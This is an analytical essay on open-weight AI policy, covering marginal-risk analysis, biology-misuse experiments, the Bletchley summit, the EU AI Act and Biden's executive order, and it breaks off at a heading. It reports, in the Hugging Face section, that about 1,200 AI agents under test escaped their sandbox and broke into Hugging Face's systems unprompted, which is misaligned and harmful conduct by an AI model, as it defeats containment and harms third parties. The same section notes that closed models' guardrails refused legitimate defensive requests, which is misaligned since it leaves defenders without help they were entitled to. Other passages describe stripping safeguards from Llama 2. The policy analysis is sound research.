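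Seger and colleagues' case depends on a forecast, which is its weak point. They recommended acting as if the next generation of models could be extremely dangerous, relying partly on Anthropic's 2023 prediction that AI might substantially help someone misuse biology within two to three years. The irreversibility of publication is a strong reason to test carefully beforehand, but developers can't infer from it how likely the harm is or how much of it would happen even without publication.

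### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues tried to answer that last question using the idea of marginal risk, which they define as the risk that open models add to what closed models and existing tools, such as web search, already make possible. The NTIA later used the idea in its own study. The 25 authors were hardly neutral, since several, including Joelle Pineau and Arvind Narayanan, had signed the joint statement. But anyone can use their method, and it does not always favour open models.

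It has six steps. They tried it on the use of AI to search software for security flaws, with these results in early 2024:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to states, and they want to find flaws automatically.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long had automated tools, including programs that bombard software with odd inputs until it fails. They need just one usable flaw, while a defender has to worry about all of them.
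3. Establish the existing defences. Companies protect systems in layers, so that one flaw does not expose everything. They also run the attackers' tools on their own software and pay outsiders who report faults.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which an attacker had successfully used one for this purpose. When they showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same faulty piece of code, both spotted the flaw. The owner of a closed model can watch its customers, but it will struggle to tell a criminal from a security engineer, because both ask for the same thing.
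5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Language models were already helping them test more of their code, and Google was using such models to explain how malicious files worked.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis takes for granted that defenders will keep better access to the best tools than attackers have, that they will spend money on using them, and that stronger models will not drastically change the balance.

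Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. For fake sexual images of real people, the same steps led them to the opposite conclusion. Image editors had made such pictures possible for years, but open models made them easy for people with no skill, and victims had already suffered. The models could run on an iPhone or a laptop, so it was too late to contain them. The researchers recommended acting against the distribution of the images and of models built specially to make them.

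Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that only one, on computer-generated images of child sexual abuse, covered them all. Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks offered no evidence that open models had contributed to any, and did not compare open models with closed ones. Kapoor and colleagues said that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. Weak evidence of added risk also does not show that the added risk is small, particularly when few people have looked for it.

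A more serious limit, in a debate that began with warnings of extinction, is that the method covers only known kinds of deliberate misuse. In a footnote, Kapoor and colleagues set aside scenarios in which AI itself takes over as speculative, and they acknowledge that their framework cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of. Someone who shares Hinton's fears could therefore accept all their findings and still hold those fears. The framework also provides no way to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits.

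If analysts always compare a new open model with the last one, each release may look harmless while the total risk grows. Suppose each of ten releases makes some kind of attack 5 per cent more likely than it was after the previous release. No single release would cause much alarm, but together they would make the attack 63 per cent more likely. Analysts can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023.

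According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not measure models systematically against such baselines. The paper adds that a comparison on the day of release cannot show how much harm will follow, since users may later modify the model. It proposes fixed triggers for retesting, which can at least warn defenders.

### Two experiments on biological misuse

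Biological weapons were the most frightening example in the 2023 debate, and two groups tried to measure how much language models would help someone obtain one.

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, tested open weights by asking 17 people in the Boston area to pose as terrorists who wanted the 1918 influenza virus. The participants ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in biology. The researchers chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to its relatives, so it would probably fail to spread. Each participant spent one to three hours questioning two versions of the largest Llama 2 model, Meta's original and a copy without its safeguards, and could also search the web. The original almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the altered copy nearly always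 tried to help. No participant obtained all the information needed, although one came very close.

This is good evidence that Meta's safeguards did not hold once it released the weights. It is much weaker evidence of danger, because Gopal and colleagues had no comparison group that used the internet alone. Nobody can tell whether the participants would have got as far with a search engine, which was Kapoor and colleagues' main objection. Gopal and colleagues reply that they never claimed the information was secret, only that a patient tutor makes it easier to find and understand. That is plausible, but without a comparison group they could not measure how much easier it was.

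*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND Corporation experiment on whether language models help people plan such attacks. RAND published the results in January 2024 and announced them in a newsletter item, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (RAND, 2024). The researchers formed 12 teams of three and gave them four fictional scenarios, including one about a doomsday cult. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a language model, a different one for each. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan of attack, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Four biology experts and four security experts then rated how workable each plan was on a scale from 1 to 9.

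The teams with a model scored 3.30 on average and those without one scored 3.52. The difference of 0.22 points could easily be chance, since a gap at least that large would turn up about 64 times in 100 if the models had no effect. None of the plans was good enough to carry out. The results of three extra teams, all with access to a model, hint that a team's own knowledge and research mattered more. Two teams without much knowledge of biology or language models ranked last and third from last among all 15. A team skilled at getting round safeguards ranked first, but its score came mainly from reading scientific papers, and fewer experts judged its plan.

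Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not assist with planning such an attack. But the experiment had only twelve teams, and by a standard calculation from the published figures, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. The experiment also ended with a written plan, so it did not test whether anyone could do the laboratory work. The result is somewhat more credible because it came from RAND, whose head had called for licences, and it did not support his position.

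Neither experiment answers the question about open weights. Gopal and colleagues removed the safeguards but did not compare the model with the internet alone. RAND made that comparison but did not study the removal of safeguards from published weights. Several RAND teams complained that their model refused to answer, a problem that a user of open weights could have avoided by removing the safeguards. A proper test would need at least three groups: one with the internet alone, one with a closed model and its safeguards, and one with an equally capable open model without safeguards.

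### The evidence in 2026

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a much larger biology experiment, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They put 153 beginners in a real laboratory and randomly gave some of them language models as well as the internet. About 5 per cent of those with models completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those without, which was not a statistically significant difference. Those with models did somewhat better in four of the five individual tasks. The trial tested the practical work that RAND had left out, and it is the best reason so far to doubt that a chatbot can turn a beginner into a capable virologist.

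But the trial tested AI help in general, using models from mid-2025, and did not compare open weights with closed services. Its participants were beginners, so it shows little about what a model could do for someone with laboratory training. The results are reassuring about open models only to the extent that those models were no more capable or more willing to help than the ones tested.

The gap between open and closed models therefore matters. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. If similar gaps held in biology, open models would have matched the models in Hong and colleagues' trial by around the end of 2025 and far surpassed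 them by the autumn of 2026.

Advocates of open models can argue that when the lag behind closed models is short, publication adds little, since anyone with a credit card could have had the same abilities from a closed service a few months earlier. This argument is weaker the better the closed service's safeguards work, because an open release makes the abilities available without them. A cautious regulator can treat the lag as a warning period. If a dangerous ability is discovered in a closed model, defenders have four to seven months to prepare before it can be downloaded. Anderljung and colleagues gave the example of monitoring a model for 12 months before publishing it if its risks were uncertain, which is longer than the entire lag.

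Neither estimate measures harm. Test scores show what a model can do under good conditions, and a four-month delay may matter little for writing essays but give a company time it needs to fix its software before attackers can exploit it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review led by Yoshua Bengio, supports part of each side's case. It notes that open weights help researchers and people with few resources. It also repeats Seger and colleagues' warnings and adds that misuse is harder to trace outside a company's service. Because the report reviews existing research, it does not fill the gap in experimental evidence on how much harm open weights add.

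### Hugging Face defends itself with a Chinese model

In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, attacked Hugging Face. According to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents when they escaped their isolated test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems without any human telling them to attack the company.

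Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, but the models' guardrails blocked several requests. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, said this was because the guardrails "couldn't determine that we were trying to defend versus attacking", in an interview quoted in Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). They ran it on their own computers, so the stolen passwords and other evidence in the records never left the company. Jernite said GLM-5.2 helped them contain the attack very quickly.

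Jernite was also one of Kapoor's co-authors in 2024, when they doubted that the owner of a closed model could tell malicious searches for flaws from legitimate ones. In July 2026 that difficulty led closed models to refuse a defender's requests. The incident also contradicted the assumption in the co-authors' sixth step that defenders would have better access to the best tools. The attackers were running on OpenAI's most advanced models, one of them unreleased, while the defenders had to find a substitute.

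This case is the most concrete support yet for the claim that open weights can make people safer. A company under attack used GLM-5.2 without needing anyone's permission or having to show its secrets to a supplier. The case is also evidence against equating closed models with safety, since the attack came from inside a company that kept its weights private.

This is still one case, told mostly by the victim, Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. Nobody repeated the analysis using a closed model with its guardrails off, so it is unclear how much GLM-5.2 contributed beyond not refusing the requests. Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 as a tool, which criminals can also download. They did not find a flaw in it or make it safer, so their success did not depend on the kind of scrutiny that advocates had praised in 2023. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher quoted in CNA's *Chinese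 AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost of US*, thought that restricting defenders while attackers had capable models put defenders at a disadvantage. He expected the gap to widen as open models without guardrails improved. That prediction supports giving defenders capable models, but it also implies that open models will become more dangerous in attackers' hands.

OpenAI addressed the problem by adding Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which lets approved customers use its models for security work. Seger and colleagues had proposed a similar arrangement for researchers in 2023. If Hugging Face had been enrolled before the attack, it might not have needed GLM-5.2. An analyst quoted by CNA also wanted American companies to redesign access to their models for such work rather than simply drop the guardrails.

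But a programme of this kind works only for organisations that the supplier has already approved, and a well-known AI company will be approved sooner than a small hospital. The hospital would also have to send its records to the supplier in the middle of an emergency. Mint reports that Hugging Face advised organisations to prepare before anything goes wrong by choosing and checking a capable model that runs on their own machines. A hospital can follow that advice only if someone keeps publishing capable models.

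## How the appeals were received at Bletchley and in Europe

The British government had put open models on the summit's agenda two weeks before Mozilla published the joint statement. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme of 16 October lists open source under a roundtable on unpredictable advances in AI and, next to licensing, under another on what national policymakers should do. The advocates therefore did not have to persuade the government to discuss open models, but it is much harder to show that they changed anything.

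### What British officials had already written

The UK Government published its discussion paper *Frontier AI* on 25 October, six days before the joint statement. *Frontier AI* states that open release makes a model permanently available, and that anyone can cheaply fine-tune it to make it more capable or to remove its safeguards. But it also calls open release "essential for innovation" and for research into AI safety.

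The officials did not treat closed services as safe either. Developers had trained an open model called Alpaca on the answers of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Alpaca lacked GPT-3.5's safety features. A closed service may also take less skill to misuse than an open model. The paper also covers LeCun's main worry. It warns that a few companies might come to dominate the market and links this to manipulation, surveillance and an erosion of democratic norms. Its reviewers included Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, and Arvind Narayanan, who would later sign Mozilla's.

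A second paper, the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), listed the choice between a controlled service and open-sourcing among the decisions that developers should take with care, but left that choice to them. Officials thought that a service gives a company significantly more means of dealing with misuse, according to the law firm Wiggin's *UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology publishes paper on emerging processes*. Neither paper was government policy.

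### Who was in the room

Supporters of open-source AI were well represented at the summit. The list of confirmed attendees in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes the Mozilla Foundation, Meta (which sent Nick Clegg), Mistral, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI. It also includes AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League, whose people had signed the joint statement, but not Andreessen Horowitz or the Open Source Initiative.

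The second day was far more exclusive. Matt Clifford, who had organised the summit as the prime minister's representative, told MPs on 8 November that the government had invited nine developers. Seven had already made voluntary commitments to the White House. The other two were Elon Musk's company and Mistral, which Clifford called "an important voice to have at the table" because of its focus on open source. His evidence is in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

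### What the summit texts say about open models

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on 1 November. It does not mention open source, open release or model weights. Its signatories say that developers of unusually powerful models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, without distinguishing between open and closed models.

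Clifford's evidence complicates this a little, because he said that open source "came up in the communiqué and the roundtables" and named it as one of three themes on which big questions remained unanswered. He used "communiqué" to mean the declaration. Diplomats may have discussed a sentence on open models and dropped it, or he may have been speaking loosely. He declined to describe the negotiations, so his remark cannot show that the joint statement, or anything else, altered the text.

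The roundtables left more of a trace. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) gives the chairs' summaries of the eight discussions held on the first day, and open models appear in three of them:

- Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired the session on unpredictable advances, reported that open models help transparency and research but that nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after release. His group thought this merited "particular concern" about misuse, and wanted an open discussion of risks and benefits.
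- In the session on international cooperation, chaired by Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, participants noted that open models can spread quickly between countries.
- The scientists' session, under the British government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, concluded that people should discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly", and that the size of the model matters.

The session on national policy was the one that should have dealt with the advocates' demands, because its topic included licensing and open source, but its published summary mentions neither.

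Yi was gloomier in his spoken remarks, quoted in ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. He recalled how much his generation of computer scientists had gained from Linux, but doubted whether the open-source approach could continue for very large models. The Chinese delegation called for countries to share AI knowledge on open-source terms, according to *Day 1 of UK's AI safety summit* in the newsletter Ben's Bites. Some readers made the summaries sound harsher than they were. For example, the forum post *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans* paraphrases Yi's group as thinking open models "perhaps should be discouraged", which is not in the official text.

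Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, said the roundtables she attended reached no real consensus. She compared the case for open source to letting anyone have a gun, but added that banning open source would give all the power to the big companies.

The UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), published on 2 November, lists the debate about open models among eight subjects for future meetings. It says that such models might pose particular safety risks but might also promote innovation and transparency. Officials had written much the same on 25 October, in warmer language.

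Both sides of the argument appeared in the government's papers before 31 October and in its summaries afterwards, so there is no sign that the joint statement changed the government's wording. The comparison is limited because different people wrote the texts for different purposes, but showing that the advocates influenced the summit would require a draft that the government later softened.

### The testing agreement

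The most practical result for open models came from the small meeting on the second day. According to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), Meta and Mistral were among the companies that took part. Clifford said all nine developers agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. The agreement was not binding, and he admitted a company could abandon it the next day.

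He also said that governments should test a model in whatever form the public will get it. Officials can test a chatbot if that is what a company offers, but if the company plans to publish the model, "the testing really needs to happen on the full model", since users will be able to do anything with it. Britain had not asked the closed laboratories for their weights, so an open developer would face a more thorough test than a closed one.

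Because this duty ends before publication, Meta and Mistral could accept it without giving up open release. But the companies and governments did not settle what should happen if a model passed its tests as a chatbot but failed them as a downloadable model, and Clifford did not say either.

### Britain after the summit

Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, was more explicit about open source than any of the summit documents. He told reporters during the summit that there should be a very high bar to restricting it, and pointed to tiny start-ups that had used it to become billion-dollar companies within months. His reason was economic and had little to do with the joint statement's safety argument.

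Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, used almost the same words in May 2024 when he promised "a very high bar for any restrictions on open source", according to the Computing opinion piece *How the UK can stay one move ahead in AI policy chess*. On the same day, Britain's AI Safety Institute published its testing software as open source.

These promises required little of the government at the time. It had left an AI bill out of its legislative programme that November, and Emran Mian, a senior official, told the same committee as Clifford that he had seen no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed. Britain had no plans to introduce the licences that the advocates opposed. The European Union was a real test of their appeals, because its institutions were in the last weeks of negotiating a binding law. As Clifford told the MPs, the EU had not yet settled how to regulate the most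 powerful general-purpose models, "if at all".

### Mistral and the three governments

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021 regulated uses of AI, with strict rules for high-risk ones such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of foundation models, regardless of how their customers used the models. Mistral, founded in Paris in the spring of 2023, would have had to meet these duties.

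In mid-November, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, publicly argued that the Act should remain a product safety law. He reasoned that a company selling a medical chatbot would have to show it was safe, and would therefore demand good models and testing tools from its suppliers. In his view, the law could thus reach model developers through their customers, without separate rules. Cédric O, the former digital minister, who by then advised Mistral and held shares in it, also argued the company's case.

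Mensch's position is close to what LeCun had told the US Senate, and it has the same weakness, since product rules do not apply to a fraudster who sells nothing. It also conflicts with that of Mark Surman of Mozilla, who wanted liability to extend to the laboratory that trained the model. Mensch and Surman had both signed the joint statement two weeks earlier, which shows that it committed them to little on regulation.

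France, Germany and Italy then took a very similar position in a joint paper that became public on 18 November. They wanted the Act to regulate applications of AI, and wanted the developers of foundation models to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing what the model can do and where it fails. There would be no penalties at first, though the governments allowed for them later if developers repeatedly broke the codes.

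Mistral surely helped to shape French policy, but France also had its own reasons to protect a national champion. Germany had a champion too in Aleph Alpha, another company on the Bletchley list. The order of events doesn't show how much of the paper was due to lobbying and how much to industrial policy. Jean-Noël Barrot signed the joint statement, but it was so vague that his signature is little evidence either way.

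The three governments' proposal would have eased regulation for every developer of foundation models, including OpenAI and Google, so it was also not really about openness. The advocates had warned that regulation would entrench the incumbents, yet the most powerful governments on their side wanted to ease it for the incumbents too.

On the night of 8 December 2023, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to keep binding duties for foundation models, which the AI Act calls general-purpose AI models, and to add an exemption for open-source ones.

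### What the Act gives open models

The exemption, in Article 53, frees developers from some duties if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if they publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. It does not apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold under discussion in the United States.

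| Duty of the developer | Closed model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for respecting copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect it against theft | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

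The exemption is narrow. It mostly removes paperwork whose purpose is already partly served by publishing the model. Open developers still have duties on copyright and training data, and using an open-source model does not reduce a company's obligations when it puts the model in a high-risk product.

The label "open source" matters more in the EU than it did in the American proposals of 2023. The Commission said in guidelines of July 2025 that a licence does not qualify as open source if it limits use to research or restricts companies with more than a certain number of users. Llama 2's licence would fail that test because it sets a threshold of 700 million monthly users. Meta would have had to meet the same paperwork duties as a closed developer, although anyone could download its model.

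Developers of the largest models have the same duties whether or not the models are open. None of these duties bans publishing weights outright. But if the tests find a serious risk that only monitoring or withdrawal could contain, the developer would have to keep the weights private to comply, much as in the third row of Anderljung and colleagues' scheme.

### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Once a model's weights have been openly released, such an order could only stop the developer from distributing more copies.

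Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. They include Meta's Llama 3.1, whose largest version took almost four times the threshold computation to train. There has therefore been little time to see whether the exemption protects small developers or whether the systemic-risk duties deter large ones from publishing their models. In July 2025 Mistral agreed to sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they meet the duties, but Meta refused.

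Mistral's interests had also changed by then. In February 2024, less than three months after the deal on the Act, it released its most capable model, Mistral Large, as a closed service and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Because the model was closed, it could not benefit from the open-source exemption.

### An exemption compared with a study

The United States ordered a study of open weights at about the time Europe was writing its exemption. A developer in Europe can work out its obligations from its licence and training computation before spending money on a release. The American study did not provide that certainty, but it allowed officials to look for evidence of marginal risk before they chose a rule. European legislators had no such evidence when they settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and used computation as a proxy for danger.

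Critics still found the European law too burdensome. The opinion piece in Computing called it overly prescriptive and said it risked regulatory capture, partly because companies pay to take part in the bodies that write its technical standards. That complaint is stronger for high-risk products than for open models below the threshold, whose developers have few duties under the law.

A statute is also harder to undo than a president's order, but the European exemption can shrink without a repeal. The threshold is a fixed amount of computation and developers keep using more, so more of the best open models will lose the exemption unless the Commission raises the threshold, which the Act allows.

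## The Executive Order and the question of influence

Biden's executive order left American developers free to publish model weights. Companies training the largest models had to report to the government, whether or not they planned to release the weights, and the Department of Commerce had nine months to consult the public about open weights and advise the president. People often credit the open-source advocates with this outcome, assuming that the White House would otherwise have restricted publication. If they are right, the advocates must have reached the drafters and changed the text before the order was issued on 30 October 2023.

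### Which models the order covered

The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), fills 36 pages and ranges from work visas to synthetic DNA. The provisions on open models are in section 4, which deals with safety and security. They rely on the term "dual-use foundation model", which covers a model that meets all of these conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data.
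- The training generally used self-supervision, which means that the model learned by predicting parts of its own data and did not need people to label examples.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights.
- People can apply it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

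The Executive Order gives three examples of such tasks. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might automatically find and exploit security flaws in many targets. Or it might escape human control through deception, the example closest to the warnings of extinction.

A model counted as dual-use even if its developer had added safeguards against these abilities. The drafters evidently expected some users to get round safeguards, but they applied the rule to both open and closed models, so publishing a model's weights did not change its status.

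Andreessen Horowitz and its fellow signatories thought the definition was too broad. Its wording is open to argument, since engineers could reasonably disagree about whether a modification is easy. But the order also set computing-power thresholds that helped determine who had to report in 2023.

### Reports without licences

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing a potential dual-use foundation model or showed an intention to develop one. The companies had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and possessed the model weights, how they protected the weights, the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer.

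The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies only had to report the results of any tests they had already run on subjects such as biological weapons, software flaws and a model's ability to copy itself.

Section 4.2 did not require anyone to get permission to train or release a model, or require companies to tell the government that they planned to publish one. A company could report alarming test results and publish the weights the next day without breaking any rule in the section. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework was much stricter, because it would have allowed an oversight body to refuse a licence.

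Some readers thought the clause about keeping weights secure restricted open release. The Soufan Center (2023), which studies global security, wrote that developers had to protect their weights and that this effectively stopped them from opening dual-use models. The clause only requires a company to describe the protective measures it takes. A company planning an open release could have reported that it guarded the weights until publication and not afterwards. It would have struggled to say who possessed the weights after that, but giving an incomplete answer would have been a much smaller problem for it than a ban.

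In VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND, said that the provisions on securing weights were already part of companies' voluntary commitments to the White House. Meta had joined those commitments and continued to publish weights.

The Secretary of Commerce could decide which models and computers the reporting duties covered. Until then, these interim thresholds applied:

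| What the company had | Threshold for reporting |
|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data centre with very fast internal connections | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second |

A cluster exactly at the last threshold would reach the first, 10^26 operations, in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, if it ran at full capacity without a pause. Real training runs achieve much less than the theoretical maximum speed. At 40 per cent of it, the same run would take about a month.

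The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower, presumably because a model that specialises in genetic sequences might be dangerous at a much smaller size. The order doesn't make clear whether companies had to report biological models with fewer than tens of billions of parameters. The interim rule refers to "any model" above the threshold, but the reporting duty applies to companies developing dual-use foundation models.

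### How far Llama 2 was from the threshold

Engineers estimate the computation used in training by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), then by six. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more.

The largest version of Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens:

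6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations

The general threshold of 10^26 operations is about 119 times this figure. Meta could have reached it by training a model of the same size on 238 trillion tokens or, more realistically, by making the model ten times larger and using twelve times as much text. The formula is approximate, but even if it were wrong by a factor of two, Llama 2 would still be far below the threshold. Llama 2 exceeded the biological threshold more than eightfold, but that threshold did not apply because Meta had trained the model on text.

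In 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1. Training its largest version took more computation than the EU's threshold but less than 40 per cent of the American threshold, so Biden's interim rule would not have required a report on it.

When Andreessen Horowitz complained that the reporting duties would burden small companies and open-source developers, the general threshold did not cover any existing model, open or closed. Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who had worked in Biden's White House, had told senators in September that 10^26 was several times larger than anything yet built. The complaint makes more sense as a forecast, since the law firm Fenwick, in *Key Provisions and Impacts of Biden's Executive Order on AI Regulation*, expected the threshold to catch more companies as models grew, including small and medium-sized ones. But the order instructs the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical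 conditions regularly, so a later secretary could have raised the threshold to keep small companies out, or lowered it.

### Open weights go to consultation

Section 4.6 is about dual-use foundation models whose weights are "widely available". It begins by stating that publishing weights can substantially benefit innovation but also create substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards.

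Biden assigned the subject to the head of the NTIA, part of the Department of Commerce, and required consultation with the Secretary of State. The NTIA had to ask companies, academics and campaigners about the dangers of people fine-tuning open models or removing their safeguards, the benefits for innovation and research, and possible voluntary, regulatory or international ways of managing both. Its report to the president was due within 270 days, by 26 July 2024, and had to include recommendations on regulation. The order did not rule out restrictions, but the NTIA eventually found too little evidence to justify them.

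The Department of Homeland Security, like the NTIA, could recommend restrictions. Section 4.4 gave its secretary 180 days to report on AI models that might help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The report had to recommend ways of regulating or overseeing "the training, deployment, publication, or use" of such models. The department could therefore have proposed a ban on publishing the most dangerous ones about three months before the NTIA's deadline. Biden had postponed the decision and given it to two departments, so it is too strong to say that he chose a study over a restriction.

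Section 4.6 may have been a concession to people who feared open models. The usual account also assumes that the drafters began with a restriction and that the advocates persuaded them to soften it. But the order could have said nothing about open weights, which would have suited Meta better than an official inquiry into the risks of what it was doing that could lead to regulation.

Those people were active in Washington too. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had complained to Meta in June about the leak of its first LLaMA model. At a hearing on 19 September, transcribed in the U.S. Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advanced Technology* (2023), Senator Maggie Hassan recalled a researcher telling senators the previous week that his team had got Meta's AI to give instructions for a biological weapon in a few hours, for $800. Mitt Romney, the senior Republican at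 the hearing, mentioned proposals for experts to test each new generation of AI before it was released to the public or "put on open source". Section 4.6 uses the risk that worried Hassan as its example.

### What the advocates had done by 30 October

The two best-known appeals came too late to influence the order. The joint statement appeared on 31 October, the day after Biden signed the order. The letter from Andreessen Horowitz and others, which objected to provisions of the order, was public by 2 November, according to Fenwick.

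Officials could conceivably have known of the joint statement before its publication. About 70 people signed it at the start, and the organisers are very unlikely to have collected their names overnight, so a copy might have reached the White House during the previous week. There is no evidence that one did, and Mozilla did not claim credit for the study.

The advocates had made their case in other ways before the signing:

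| Date in 2023 | Event | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, testified on the same panel as Jason Matheny, the head of RAND | A House committee |
| 18 July | Meta released Llama 2 with a statement of support | The public |
| July | Meta joined the voluntary commitments on AI safety | The White House |
| July to September | Meta spent $5.1 million on federal lobbying on many subjects | Federal officials |
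| 19 September | Yann LeCun testified about open models | The Senate Intelligence Committee |
| The week before the signing | Marc Andreessen and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI spoke at an AI Insight Forum | Senators |
| 29 October | LeCun accused the heads of rival companies of lobbying for regulatory capture | The public |

Most of this advocacy was addressed to Congress or the public, but the order came from the White House. Tech Policy Press lists Delangue among the witnesses at a congressional hearing in June, so legislators could question a leading supporter of open models four months before the order. White House officials, who follow hearings and the news, would have known that Meta and others defended open weights, but that doesn't show that they changed the draft in response.

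Meta's most direct known contact with the White House was over the voluntary commitments. Meta had just published a powerful model, so it very probably discussed open weights while negotiating promises about security. These negotiations are the best place to look for influence, but neither side has published an account of what Meta asked for, and Meta's lobbying filings do not record what its lobbyists said.

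It is easier to check whether other campaigns influenced the order. Axios' *Draft AI executive order features civil rights, immigration* (2023), a report on a leaked draft, mentions that dozens of organisations were pressing the White House to make its AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles on matters such as privacy and discrimination, binding on the government. Readers can compare that demand with the text of the order, but the advocates of open models made no equivalent demand before the signing to compare with section 4.6.

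The wording of section 4.6 offers little evidence of who influenced it. Its references to innovation and safety research resemble what LeCun told the Senate, but Anderljung and colleagues, who wanted tight controls on dangerous models, had also called open release a public good. In its discussion paper of 25 October, a week before the joint statement, the British government weighed benefits against risks much as the order did. By late October, officials could have taken this balance from almost anyone who had written seriously about the subject, including people who favoured licences.

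### The leaked drafts

Journalists had copies of a draft by 27 October, three days before Biden signed the order. Bloomberg Government obtained a 111-page draft dated 23 October, and Axios saw a draft with the same date that was more than 100 pages long. VentureBeat's *White House AI executive order said to be 100 pages* quotes a source who read the order before its release and called it the longest he could recall.

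Press reports from before the signing already described much of what mattered to large developers. Bloomberg's article, published by the South China Morning Post as *Biden to sign executive order requiring companies building powerful AI models*, reports that developers of powerful systems would have to tell the government about their training and testing. Axios reports a computing-power threshold that would apply until the Secretary of Commerce set the technical conditions. Both provisions are in the final text.

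The Axios report wrongly describes models above the threshold as "considered malicious". It seems to be describing part of section 4.2, which requires American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models. In the final version, a model above the threshold is considered to have abilities that someone could use in malicious cyber activity. This concerns how people might misuse the model, and would not have put open models under suspicion simply for being open.

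Axios does not mention open weights. Its report is a short news item about a draft of more than 100 pages, so the draft could have included section 4.6 in its final form, in some other form, or not at all. But a ban on publishing the largest models would have been big news, with obvious consequences for Meta, and a reporter who saw one would have had good reason to mention it. The omission is modest evidence that no such ban was dropped at the last minute.

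No draft restricting open weights has become public. If section 4.6 was already in the text of 23 October, LeCun's attack on 29 October came too late to produce it, and Andreessen's appearance before senators that week probably did too. Any influence would then have come from earlier and quieter contacts. If the 23 October draft instead contained a restriction, someone removed it in the final week, when the advocates were becoming louder, which would suggest that their public appeals had some influence.

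### RAND's part in section 4

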